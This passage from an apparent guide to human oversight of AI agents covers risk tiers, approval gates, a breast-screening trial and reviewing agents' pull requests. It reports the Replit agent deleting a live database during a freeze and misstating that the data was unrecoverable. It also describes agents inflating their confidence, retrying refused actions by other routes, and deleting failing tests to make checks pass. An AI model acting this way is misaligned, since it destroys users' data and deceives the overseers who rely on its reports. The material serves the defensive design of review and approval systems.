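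The shop can't carefully review the additional 36 changes, and unfinished work becomes outdated while it waits, so pausing the agents is less wasteful than it looks, even though the shop pays for tools that stand idle. When the queue is full, someone also has to decide which tasks matter most, which is a better use of a manager's time than chasing approvals. The agents could do other work in the meantime, such as testing the changes already in the queue, as long as this doesn't add to what people have to read.

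The remaining option is to review less. The shop might read the riskier changes in full and give the others a shorter look or an automated check. This is reasonable if the shop decides in advance which changes get a full review, based on the harm each could do. If reviewers instead work through the queue until they run out of time, a change that lets customers open each other's invoices may go unread.

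## Deciding which actions and outputs need a person

The shop can decide which of the agents' 90 daily changes get a full review by sorting work into risk tiers, which are groups of actions or outputs that get the same level of review.

### Five questions

Whether an action needs human review depends mostly on five questions. Can anyone undo the action? How many people or systems could it affect? Would somebody notice a mistake in time to limit the harm? Does it involve money, privacy or legal rights? Does judging it take knowledge that only a person has? The table applies these questions to four things an agent might do.

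| | Delete a production database | Edit a draft | Pay a supplier | Refuse a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Only with a recent, working backup | Yes | Sometimes, if the supplier or bank cooperates | On paper, but not a missed rent payment |
| How many could it affect? | Every customer | One document | One supplier and the firm's cash | One household, or thousands if the agent repeats the error |
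| Would anyone notice in time? | Quickly, but after the loss | Yes, at the next reading | Perhaps at the end of the month | Perhaps never, if the applicant doesn't appeal |
| Money, privacy or rights? | Often all three | Usually none | Money | Legal rights |
| Human knowledge? | Rarely | A little | Whether the goods arrived intact | The applicant's circumstances |
| Treatment | Block it, with a person approving any exception | No review until someone wants to publish it | A person approves large or unusual payments | A person decides before the refusal takes effect |

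The most worrying answer should set the tier, because averaging the answers could hide a terrible one among several mild ones. For example, people would notice the loss of a production database within minutes, but noticing it quickly wouldn't recover the data.

The need for human knowledge affects whether a person or a program does the checking more than it affects how much checking is done. A simple rule can block every attempt to delete the database, so a person gets involved only when someone actually wants the deletion. A program can match a supplier's invoice to an order, but it can't detect that the boxes arrived crushed unless somebody recorded it.

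The same system may need different levels of review for opposite decisions. A benefits office might let an agent approve straightforward claims but have it pass every proposed refusal to a person, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without food. The office would still need to check some approvals, because few people report a mistake in their favour.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones for a person to approve. However, an AI model classified the calls, and the sample over-represents long jobs with many repeated edits. An agent that emails customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

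### Rules, risk scores and the agent's own confidence

No one has time to answer five questions about each action by hand, but a fixed rule can sort actions by something a computer can check, such as the folder a change touches or the size of a payment. For example, the shop could put every change to its login and payment code in the highest tier. Everyone can read the rule in advance, and it gives the same result every time. But it covers only what its author thought of. A change to a shared date function may sit in a harmless-looking folder and still put the wrong tax period on every invoice.

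Rules that check one action at a time also miss large totals. If payments over £1,000 need approval, an agent can pay one supplier £900 twenty times, and £18,000 leaves the account without anyone approving it. This can happen innocently, if the agent pays each line of a long invoice separately. An agent could also delete customer records one at a time, or several agents could each cut the same price by 5%. The remedy is to keep running totals across all agents, such as money paid per supplier per week, and require approval when a total passes its limit.

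A second AI model can instead score each action for risk, using context that a fixed rule would ignore. If the model sees only one action at a time, as it did in Anthropic's study, its scores miss totals that build up over several actions, just as fixed rules do. Scores can also be surprisingly low. One group of actions, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although a rule about money would have sent every trade to a person. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, so some may have deserved a low score.

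A model may also judge the same action differently from one run to the next. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran test cases repeatedly to find those that its automated classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. It usually traced the inconsistency to vague instructions. Suppose a classifier allows a dangerous command on six runs out of ten. If the runs are independent, an agent that tries the command three times has about a 94% chance of having it allowed at least once.

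The simplest method is to ask the agent how sure it is and send only the doubtful work to a person. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 hard coding tasks. A reviewing agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, estimated the chance that each finished change worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

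A team could correct for consistent optimism by requiring a higher score, but the estimates also barely separated good work from bad. Given one change that worked and one that didn't, the agents rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. If a team had accepted everything with an estimate of at least 70%, about 72% of the faulty changes would have skipped human review. That share fell to 45% when the reviewing agent was told to look for bugs first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable, finding agents' confidence useful for ranking work but too high to read as a probability.

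These models are about a year old. Newer ones would complete more of the tasks, which would narrow the gap between estimate and result. But that alone wouldn't make the estimates a better way to identify failures.

Training may help agents predict their own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome of a simulated task. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This kind of confidence could help a team decide which tasks to keep for people, but would be less useful for choosing which finished changes people should read.

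An agent may also have an incentive to overstate its confidence. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what to report to a user, who would pay a fee for delegating the task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks.

Even an honest estimate covers only the chance of a mistake, not its cost. A 1% chance of destroying records worth £1 million is an expected loss of £10,000, while a 30% chance of a £5 typing error is one of £1.50. It therefore makes sense for fixed rules to set the minimum tier. A high risk score or low confidence can move an item up, but nothing the agent reports should move it down.

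### Risk-based review in breast screening

The best-tested example of risk-based review is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening where the number of radiologists depended on an AI system's risk score.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. When the system failed to produce a score, the mammogram got the standard two readers. Giving unscored items the standard human review is a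 good default for any sorting system.

An early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the score concentrated the cancers:

| AI score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final accuracy results. The workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

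| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found a larger share of the cancers, with no increase in false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's requirement that the new method be no more than 20% worse.

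The trial tested sorting and detection support together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Without the AI system's marks, the single reader assigned to most mammograms would probably have missed some cancers that a second reader would have caught.

The design may not transfer to agents, mainly because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports using one reader instead of two when the risk is low, but it provides no evidence for using none, which is what an overloaded software team usually wants to do.

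The AI system also looked for only one disease, while software teams' agents produce everything from captions to payment code. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for the cancers. Few software teams have comparable records of which changes did harm. The trial used one AI system and one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced.

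A risk score can change when its maker updates the software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. An update that raises scores for cases people already catch may therefore do little to help them find the ones they miss.

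### Sorting the shop's 90 changes

The shop can now fit its review work into the 1,080 minutes available each day. Its developers sort a typical day's changes into three tiers and allow 20 minutes for each review.

| Tier | Examples | Changes | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Payments, logins, customers' data, the agents' own permissions | 10 | Two reviewers for each | 400 |
| Medium | Order page, automatic emails to customers | 18 | One reviewer for each | 360 |
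| Low | Wording, page layout, internal notes | 62 | One reviewer for a random five | 100 |
| Total | | 90 | 43 reviews | 860 |

Utilisation is 860 ÷ 1,080, or 80%, down from 167%. If one reviewer is ill, it rises to 96%, which the team can manage for a few days. But 57 low-risk changes a day go into use unread. The five that reviewers sample help to show whether the tier is low-risk, although a week without faults is weaker evidence than it seems.

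Suppose that 5% of the changes in each tier are faulty, and that a fault does 100 units of harm in the high tier, 10 in the medium tier and 1 in the low tier. Suppose also that one reviewer catches 80% of the faults and two independent reviewers catch 96%. Tiered review then prevents about 89% of the expected harm, compared with about 38% if the team spent the same 860 minutes on 43 randomly chosen changes.

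The benefit depends on sorting changes accurately. If one of the ten high-risk changes is mistakenly put in the low tier, the share of harm prevented falls to about 82%, and that change accounts for about two-fifths of the remaining harm. Two reviewers may also catch less than 96% if they share the same blind spots or each count on the other to read carefully.

### How reviewers choose for themselves

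Many reviewers already sort work without a formal system. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, 78% of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-authored pull requests. The researchers asked how likely respondents were to accept different changes without further explanation, assuming the automated tests passed.

| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI |
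|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Rewriting code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvements | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the type of change matters whether a person or an AI wrote it. The largest gap is for rewritten code, where passing tests can't prove that nothing else changed. The survey probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about people's work always came first and the questions about AI put more emphasis on human explanation. It also relied on reviewers' accounts of what they would do rather than observations of their reviews.

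Respondents were most likely to put off or skip an AI-authored request if it had a vague description (64.9%), was very large without a clear breakdown (51.0%), or changed the software's behaviour without adding tests (51.0%). Requests with these problems tend to take more effort to review, but they aren't necessarily dangerous, and a short, well-explained change could still let customers open each other's invoices. The shop could return requests with these problems before anyone spends 20 minutes on them, but it should set the tier by the harm a fault could do.

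Many respondents found it unfair to have to do work that the submitter had skipped. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 people who gave usable answers on this subject, 43% described such frustration. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers consider stricter treatment fair when it responds to missing effort, not to the use of AI itself. A smaller group, 17%, wanted the same standard for all code, however the author produced it.

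Respondents also preferred to give people a chance to fix problems. When they suspected a newcomer of submitting careless AI work, 55.6% would ask for evidence that the newcomer understood it, and only 12.6% would close requests that looked like unedited AI output. Some wanted teams to require evidence that suits the change, such as a plan for reversing a database update. In the shop, the developer who launched the agent could supply that evidence, which would shift some of the work from the reviewer to the developer.

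### Starting strictly and moving work between tiers

A team that has just adopted an agent doesn't know which kinds of work the agent gets wrong, so there is a good case for reviewing everything at first. Full review also lets the team test its sorting rules by checking whether each fault it finds was in the right tier. To review everything, the shop would have to start with fewer changes, perhaps 45 a day. It shouldn't do this indefinitely, since long runs of sound changes are likely to make reviewers less attentive.

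Without a rule for when to relax review, people tend to relax it as they get used to the tool. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them were still paying attention. But general familiarity with an agent is weak evidence that a particular kind of action is safe.

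The shop could write a rule that a single kind of change, such as edits to product descriptions, moves down one tier once 100 consecutive full reviews, over at least four weeks, have found no fault that would have harmed a customer. Reviews done in name only don't count, so the shop also needs evidence that its reviewers catch faults. The numbers are a matter of judgement and should be higher where a fault would do more harm. Irreversible actions and decisions that take away someone's money or rights stay with a person however good the record is.

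Review should tighten faster than it relaxes. One serious fault should immediately move that kind of change back to a higher review tier. A new AI model, a new tool or wider permissions should do the same, because the earlier record came from a different system. If the fault turned up in the low-tier sample, the shop should also review similar changes it released unread.

Tightening review takes more of the reviewers' time, and the shop has only 220 spare minutes a day. If it moved a kind of work that produces 12 changes a day from the low tier to the medium tier, it would need up to 240 more minutes of review a day. At the full 240 minutes, it would have to slow the agents down until it had more reviewers or less to review.

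## Building a gate that stops an action until it is approved

Once the shop decides that deleting customers' data needs a person's approval, it has to block the deletion until someone approves it. An accident in July 2025 showed that telling the agent to ask first is not enough.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback feature brought it back.

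Lemkin's instruction was only text for the AI model to read, and models don't always follow instructions. The agent could still delete data from the live database, so the command ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only development data, and nobody would have needed to approve it.

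When work has to change live data, the agent should be able to propose an action but not carry it out. The shop can give the agent a database login that can read customer records but not delete them, and keep the login that can delete them inside the gate. If the agent then tries to delete records because it ignored its instructions, or followed malicious ones hidden in a web page, the attempt fails with an error.

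Some platforms make this hard because they offer only broad permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a Reddit report that an agent wiped a database on the hosting platform Railway. Harmless and destructive requests went through the same interface, and the poster found no good way to separate them short of approving every call. Jarmak suggests putting a service that accepts only specified operations in front of such a platform. The agent can then use the service without holding the powerful login.

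### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove 28 test accounts from the shop's live customer table. The gate needs three operations, shown here in pseudocode (a program written in near-ordinary language):

```
propose(action):
    save a new ID, the exact action, its target and an expiry time
    status = WAITING
    show the request to authorised reviewers

decide(ID, person, answer):
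    if person is authorised, status is WAITING and time remains:
        save the person, the answer and the time
        status = APPROVED or REJECTED

execute(ID):
    if status is APPROVED, time remains and the target is unchanged:
        status = RUNNING        (only one worker can do this)
        run the saved action, sending the ID with it
        save the result
        status = DONE, or UNKNOWN if no result arrives
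    otherwise:
        run nothing and tell the agent why
```

The agent can call only the first operation. It must not be able to answer its own request or edit the saved copy.

The gate also has to save the agent's place in the task, because a reviewer may take hours to answer and the agent's process may not last that long. On one of Amazon's agent-hosting services, a process that just waits for a reviewer can stop responding to health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. For longer waits, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, describes a workflow that pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the paused step. A separate approval application shows the request to the reviewer and holds the credentials needed to send back the answer and resume the workflow.

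AWS asks organisations to record who decided, what they decided, which operation it concerned, and when the reviewer received the request and answered it. The gap between those two times is the longest the reviewer could have spent on the request. If someone approved a complicated database change four seconds after the notification, they probably didn't review it properly.

### Changes after approval

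The gate runs the action it saved, not a new copy from the agent. Otherwise the agent could get approval to delete 28 accounts and then submit a command that deletes every account.

OpenAI's Codex used to have a related weakness. According to *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (2026), an independent guide, approving one command in a sequence also approved every later command in it. A developer who let the agent install packages could therefore also have let it delete a folder. Since version 0.104.0, each command has had its own approval ID.

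Even the same command can do something different an hour later. If a reviewer approves a command that runs a script, the agent could rewrite the script before the command runs. To guard against this, the gate can save a fingerprint of the script (a short code calculated from its contents) and refuse to run the command if the fingerprint has changed. Data can change too. A command to delete "all accounts created yesterday" matches different accounts after midnight, so the gate should save the 28 account numbers and delete only those.

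If the reviewer strikes three accounts off the list, the gate should save the shorter list as the approved version. Any further change the agent proposes to the list needs a new approval.

### When nobody answers

An unanswered request should expire, and the gate should treat it as refused. If silence counted as approval, the agent could act without review whenever no reviewer was available. AWS recommends sending a request that has timed out to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. With no time limit or second reviewer, the agent may stall indefinitely while the first reviewer is away.

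An approval also needs to expire. A developer who approves a price change on Friday afternoon may not want it to take effect on Monday, after a supplier has changed its prices. A short time limit suits actions whose effects depend on changing data, while an approval to publish a fixed piece of text could last for days.

Blocking an action until it is approved is not always safe. A shop's agent might find that a page is showing customers one another's addresses and ask permission to take the page down. If nobody answers, the leak continues. The shop could decide in advance that the agent may replace any page with a maintenance notice, which is easy to reverse, but still require approval for a permanent repair.

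Products differ in what they do when no one is there to approve an action. In Claude Code, unattended runs with no permission mode set start in manual mode. The software denies any call that needs approval unless the user has supplied a rule or a small program that allows it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Under its "never" approval policy, Codex doesn't stop to ask for approval. The sandbox may still limit what Codex can do, but if the user has turned on full access, no file or network limits remain. Before leaving an agent alone, a team should find out whether switching off prompts makes the tool refuse risky actions or run them.

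### Retries

Suppose the gate sends an approved £900 payment to the bank and then crashes before saving the result. When it restarts, its records don't show whether the supplier has the money. The shop may pay twice if the gate resends the payment, but the supplier may get nothing if it doesn't. Jarmak explains that better internal record-keeping cannot remove this gap between an outside system accepting an operation and the worker recording it.

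The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt at the same task. In the pseudocode, the gate sends the request's ID with the payment. A bank that has already processed that ID can return the earlier result instead of paying again. If the bank doesn't support such keys, the gate should mark the result as unknown, and someone should check the account before another attempt. A separate payment to the same supplier needs a new ID and a new approval.

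Agents also try again after a refusal, often by another route. An agent that isn't allowed to delete the rows of a table might propose replacing the table with an empty one. Sometimes the new route is safer, but a reviewer who has refused five versions may give in on the sixth, especially if each prompt looks like a new question. The gate can show earlier refusals beside the new request and pause the task after a few refusals. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

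### Rejections that don't stop the action

An approval gate can look complete and still be possible to bypass. Jarmak audited an approval queue in her own system, which she had designed to reserve certain decisions for people, and found that missing components let scripts skip the human approval step. The system also built commands without validating them, so the command that ran might not match the one the reviewer had seen. With a queue like this, a script could still carry out an action after a reviewer had rejected it and the log had recorded the rejection.

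Another of Jarmak's controls was supposed to block code changes until the agent had reproduced the fault it was fixing. When a program it needed was missing, the control stopped enforcing the rule, which engineers call failing open. A gate for dangerous actions should fail closed, meaning that nothing runs if any part of the gate is missing or broken.

A rejection can also fail to stop an action when the agent resumes. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, warns that this can happen in LangChain's software. A developer can write a rule that decides which calls need approval, and the software checks that rule again after the reviewer answers. If the rule no longer requires approval, the call runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, a rule might require approval only during office hours, which end at 5 p.m. If the agent requests a deletion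 at 4:59 p.m. and the reviewer rejects it at 5:02, the deletion goes ahead.

The shop can find faults like these by trying to defeat its gate on a practice database. A tester rejects a deletion, tries every other route to the same table, and checks that the rows are still there. Checking only for a "rejected" entry in the log would have missed the fault in Jarmak's queue. Jarmak also recommends testing timeouts, cancellations, changed actions and old approvals, and disabling each component of the gate in turn. The shop should repeat these tests when it changes the agent's permissions or adds a tool, since either could open a new route.

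### Commands, plans, batches and spending limits

One approval can cover a single command, a plan, a batch of similar actions or a sum of money. Approving single commands gives the closest control, but it interrupts reviewers constantly, and they refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. A reviewer who sees 15 separate commands may also not notice that together they move a shop to a new payment provider.

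A plan shows the purpose of the work, and people seem to read plans more closely than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans arrive before the agent has done much, so little work is wasted when a developer sends one back, and they give the developer more to disagree with. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they intervene. 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

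But the higher rejection rate doesn't prove closer reading. If 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands did, equally careful reading of both would produce these rejection rates. Plans may need changes more often because they come from the tasks that an agent is most likely to get wrong. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to another coding agent, recommends planning for ambiguous or high-impact work and skipping it for obvious fixes, and Claude Code users may do the same. Some rejections may also be requests for a small improvement.

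An approved plan doesn't by itself limit what the agent does next. After getting approval to "tidy up the customer table", an agent could harmlessly reorder the columns or delete every inactive account. To make a plan binding, the gate has to turn it into a list of permitted actions and check each later action against it. Jarmak suggests that an approved deployment plan could authorise a fixed sequence of steps on one service and one version of the code, while deletions and changes to passwords or access rules still need separate decisions.

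Batches work well for many similar actions, such as 200 refunds after a pricing mistake. The reviewer can see the total, the largest refunds and any that don't fit the pattern. The approval should cover only those 200 refunds, and the reviewer should be able to remove a doubtful one without rejecting the rest. The software also has to match each decision to the right action. LangChain's default method matches them by position in a list, so swapping two decisions could approve the wrong refund. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer method in which each decision includes the ID of its action.

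With a spending limit, a person approves a total instead of individual payments. The shop might let its agents refund up to £500 a week. The gate has to reserve the money before each refund goes out. Suppose the agents have spent £420 and two of them each propose a £60 refund at the same moment. If both check the balance before either refund goes out, both find £80 available and the total reaches £540. If the gate reserves £60 for the first, only £20 remains, and the second refund has to wait for a person. A limit caps the total loss but doesn't control who receives the money, so it suits small payments to known customers better than payments to new suppliers.

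### The answers a reviewer can give

A reviewer who can only say yes or no may approve a request that is nearly right. Current products give reviewers several other options. The Codex options in the table below come from OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, and AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* explains the last row.

| Product | What the reviewer or application can do | What to watch for |
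|---|---|---|
| Codex | Approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the session | The second choice covers actions the reviewer hasn't seen |
| LangChain | Approve, edit, reject with feedback, or respond in place of the tool | The model treats a response as a successful result, so it is the wrong way to refuse |
| Amazon Bedrock, user confirmation | Answer yes or no to a named function and its values | The developer has to build the approval screen and handle timeouts |
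| Amazon Bedrock, return of control | Receive the proposed call, then check, change, run or reject it | It applies to every action in a group, and the developer's own application has to enforce the decision |

Editing is often the most useful option, because a reviewer can correct a wrong date without making the agent start again. LangChain advises keeping edits small, since a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. Edits can also make an agent's record look better than it is. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its target or time period. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistake every time if it worked alone. The shop should not count an edited approval as a success when it decides whether to relax review.

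Approving a type of action in advance saves time, but the reviewer has to decide without seeing the specific actions that will follow. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of input, and making the approval easy to revoke. It also advises either excluding riskier operations or asking for confirmation again at set intervals. Permission to "delete files", for example, is too broad to judge in advance unless it is limited to somewhere like the temporary folder.

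### What the request should show

Even a gate that nobody can bypass will let a harmful action through if the reviewer approves it. Jarmak recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, its target and settings, the evidence behind it and its likely side effects, because they can't tell what they are deciding from a question such as "May the agent continue?" The table shows two prompts for the same change to the shop's database, after the developer has asked the agent to remove the test accounts.

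| | Weak prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` | Permanently delete 340 customer accounts (full command below) |
| Target | Not shown | The live shop database |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not shown | Only by restoring last night's backup, which would lose today's orders |
| What the developer asked for | Not shown | "Remove the 28 test accounts I made yesterday" |
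| Evidence | The agent's summary: "Cleaning up test accounts" | The gate's own count: 28 accounts created yesterday, and 312 older ones with paid orders |

The command matches any email address that contains the letters "test", including those of real customers at a firm called Greatest Gifts. A reviewer could work this out from the weak prompt, but only if they knew the database language and thought of such addresses. With the strong prompt, anyone can see the mismatch between 340 and 28.

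The gate should get the count from the database with a read-only query, not from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe its action with the same misunderstanding. The gate should also check, without relying on the agent, whether anyone can undo the action. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and the agent in the Railway case had access to the backups as well as the database. A backup that the same command or login can destroy shouldn't count as a way to undo the damage.

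AWS says an agent's reasoning, tool results and documents can be far too long for a notification, so it recommends storing the full record where the reviewer can open it and highlighting the facts that matter most to the decision. The gate could also wait ten seconds after an approval before running an irreversible command, so that a reviewer who then spots the danger can still cancel it.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

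Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that many developers don't examine an agent's actions as closely as its code. It covered 203 people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

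The survey asked about seven types of action. Developers were least likely to approve an action without close review when it involved reading passwords or other sensitive files, but 21% still often did so. For access to the internet or outside services, 36% often did. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve some type of action without close review than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some of these developers may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it.

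The figures measure self-reported habits, not mistakes, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask developers which actions they had already allowed in their settings. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, including many completed suspiciously fast.

One survey result supports better prompts. Developers who inspected diffs when reviewing code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents preview which files or resources an action will change. Nobody in the survey tried such a preview, so its benefit is still a hypothesis. People who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general, which could explain the result.

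Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. More reliable work came up in 66% of the 175 usable answers, seeing what the agent was doing and why in 35%, and firm limits on its access and actions in 34%. Ways to undo or contain mistakes came up in only 19%, although a dependable undo would let a team remove some approval prompts.

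## Reviewing finished work

An approval gate controls an agent's actions, but somebody still has to judge the finished work. Reviewing that work can prevent damage. In a case involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a human reviewer stopped a harmful contribution.

### Why agents' work is hard to review

Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to study what practitioners say about reviewing AI code. A language model labelled the relevant passages, and the researchers then built, largely by hand, a causal map of 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 links between them. The map shows what practitioners believe, but the researchers did not test whether the links are real. They warn that the sample over-represents vocal early adopters and that AI may have written some of the documents.

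Practitioners usually first mention the volume of work, which leaves reviewers too little time to read it all. They also describe a vicious circle in which reviewers who skim a change don't learn how the code works, so they are worse at reviewing the next one.

Agents' code also tends to look good whether or not it is correct. Clumsy names and uneven formatting may show where the problems are in a colleague's hurried code, but an agent's wrong tax calculation can have tidy names, helpful comments and a confident description. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Other practitioners read every line, as they would for an overconfident junior, and say this catches more faults but takes longer.

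There may also be nobody who knows why an agent's code is the way it is. A colleague can explain that they stored invoice totals in pence to avoid rounding errors. When an agent wrote the code, the reviewer may have to work out the purpose of each choice before judging it, and an explanation that the agent writes afterwards may be wrong. Keeping the original request, the approved plan and any rejected alternatives with the pull request makes the reasons easier to work out.

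### Shortcuts developers take

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often relied on the agent's plan, or took passing tests as proof, instead of reading all the code. One argued that people could stop looking at the code entirely if the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet, especially when the same agent writes the code and the tests. If the agent works from the mistaken assumption that any logged-in customer may open any invoice, its tests will probably treat that access as correct.

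Some developers skimmed the function names or the agent's summary for anything odd. This can catch an unnecessary function but is a poor way to find plausible-looking faults. Others trusted the agent because they didn't know enough to disagree. One, who had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but both agents can make the same mistake if the instructions are ambiguous.

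Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Using the shortcuts to decide what to read first is safer than using them to decide that nobody needs to read the work.

### What goes wrong in agents' pull requests

Studies of rejected and repaired pull requests give reviewers some idea of what to look for. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually examined 717 agent pull requests from popular public projects. Of the 353 that developers had rejected, 35.7% showed clear signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or being replaced by a later change. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

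Before reading a change closely, a reviewer should check whether anyone still needs it. This takes a minute and could make the full review unnecessary.

Reviewers asked for revisions or made their own in 15.4% of the 364 merged requests. These revisions mostly dealt with missing tests, settings for automated checks and the project's conventions, not the code's main function. The main function may usually have been right, or reviewers may have caught the problems that were easiest to notice. Peralta and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

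Faults that reviewers miss may show up as later repairs. *Who Finishes the Job* tracked merged pull requests for up to 30 days to see whether a later pull request fixed a fault they had introduced. Such fixes followed 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Both percentages are probably too low, because the method misses faults that nobody has noticed and repairs made after the tracking period. The data comes from the first seven months of 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

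Half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week, so that is a good time to watch a new release closely. The agent that opened the original request also opened 69.6% of the repairs. Those repairs need review too, because an agent that misunderstood the task once may misunderstand it again.

The best warning sign was the number of commits (saved steps). Among requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. Hard tasks may cause both the extra commits and the later faults. Either way, a reviewer should read the code for the invoice download more carefully if the agent needed 20 attempts than if it needed two. In other respects, requests that later needed a repair looked much like the rest when they were merged, so reviewers still have to read the code.

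### A procedure for code

Suppose the agent has finished the invoice feature and opened a pull request. A reviewer could work through it like this:

1. **Restate the request.** Before reading the agent's description, write one sentence saying what the change should do: "A logged-in customer can download their own past invoices." The word "own" is easy to lose in a long description.
2. **Judge the scope.** Compare the list of changed files with that sentence. The order page and the invoice code belong there, but a new version of the login system needs an explanation.
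3. **Read the riskiest parts first.** Start with any change to the tests or automated checks, since an agent can make a failing test "pass" by deleting or skipping it. Then read the code that decides who may open an invoice, following one request from the customer's click to the file that comes back.
4. **Check the evidence at its source.** Open the test results themselves instead of relying on the agent's statement that everything passed, and make sure they belong to the latest version of the code. Read what the important tests actually check.
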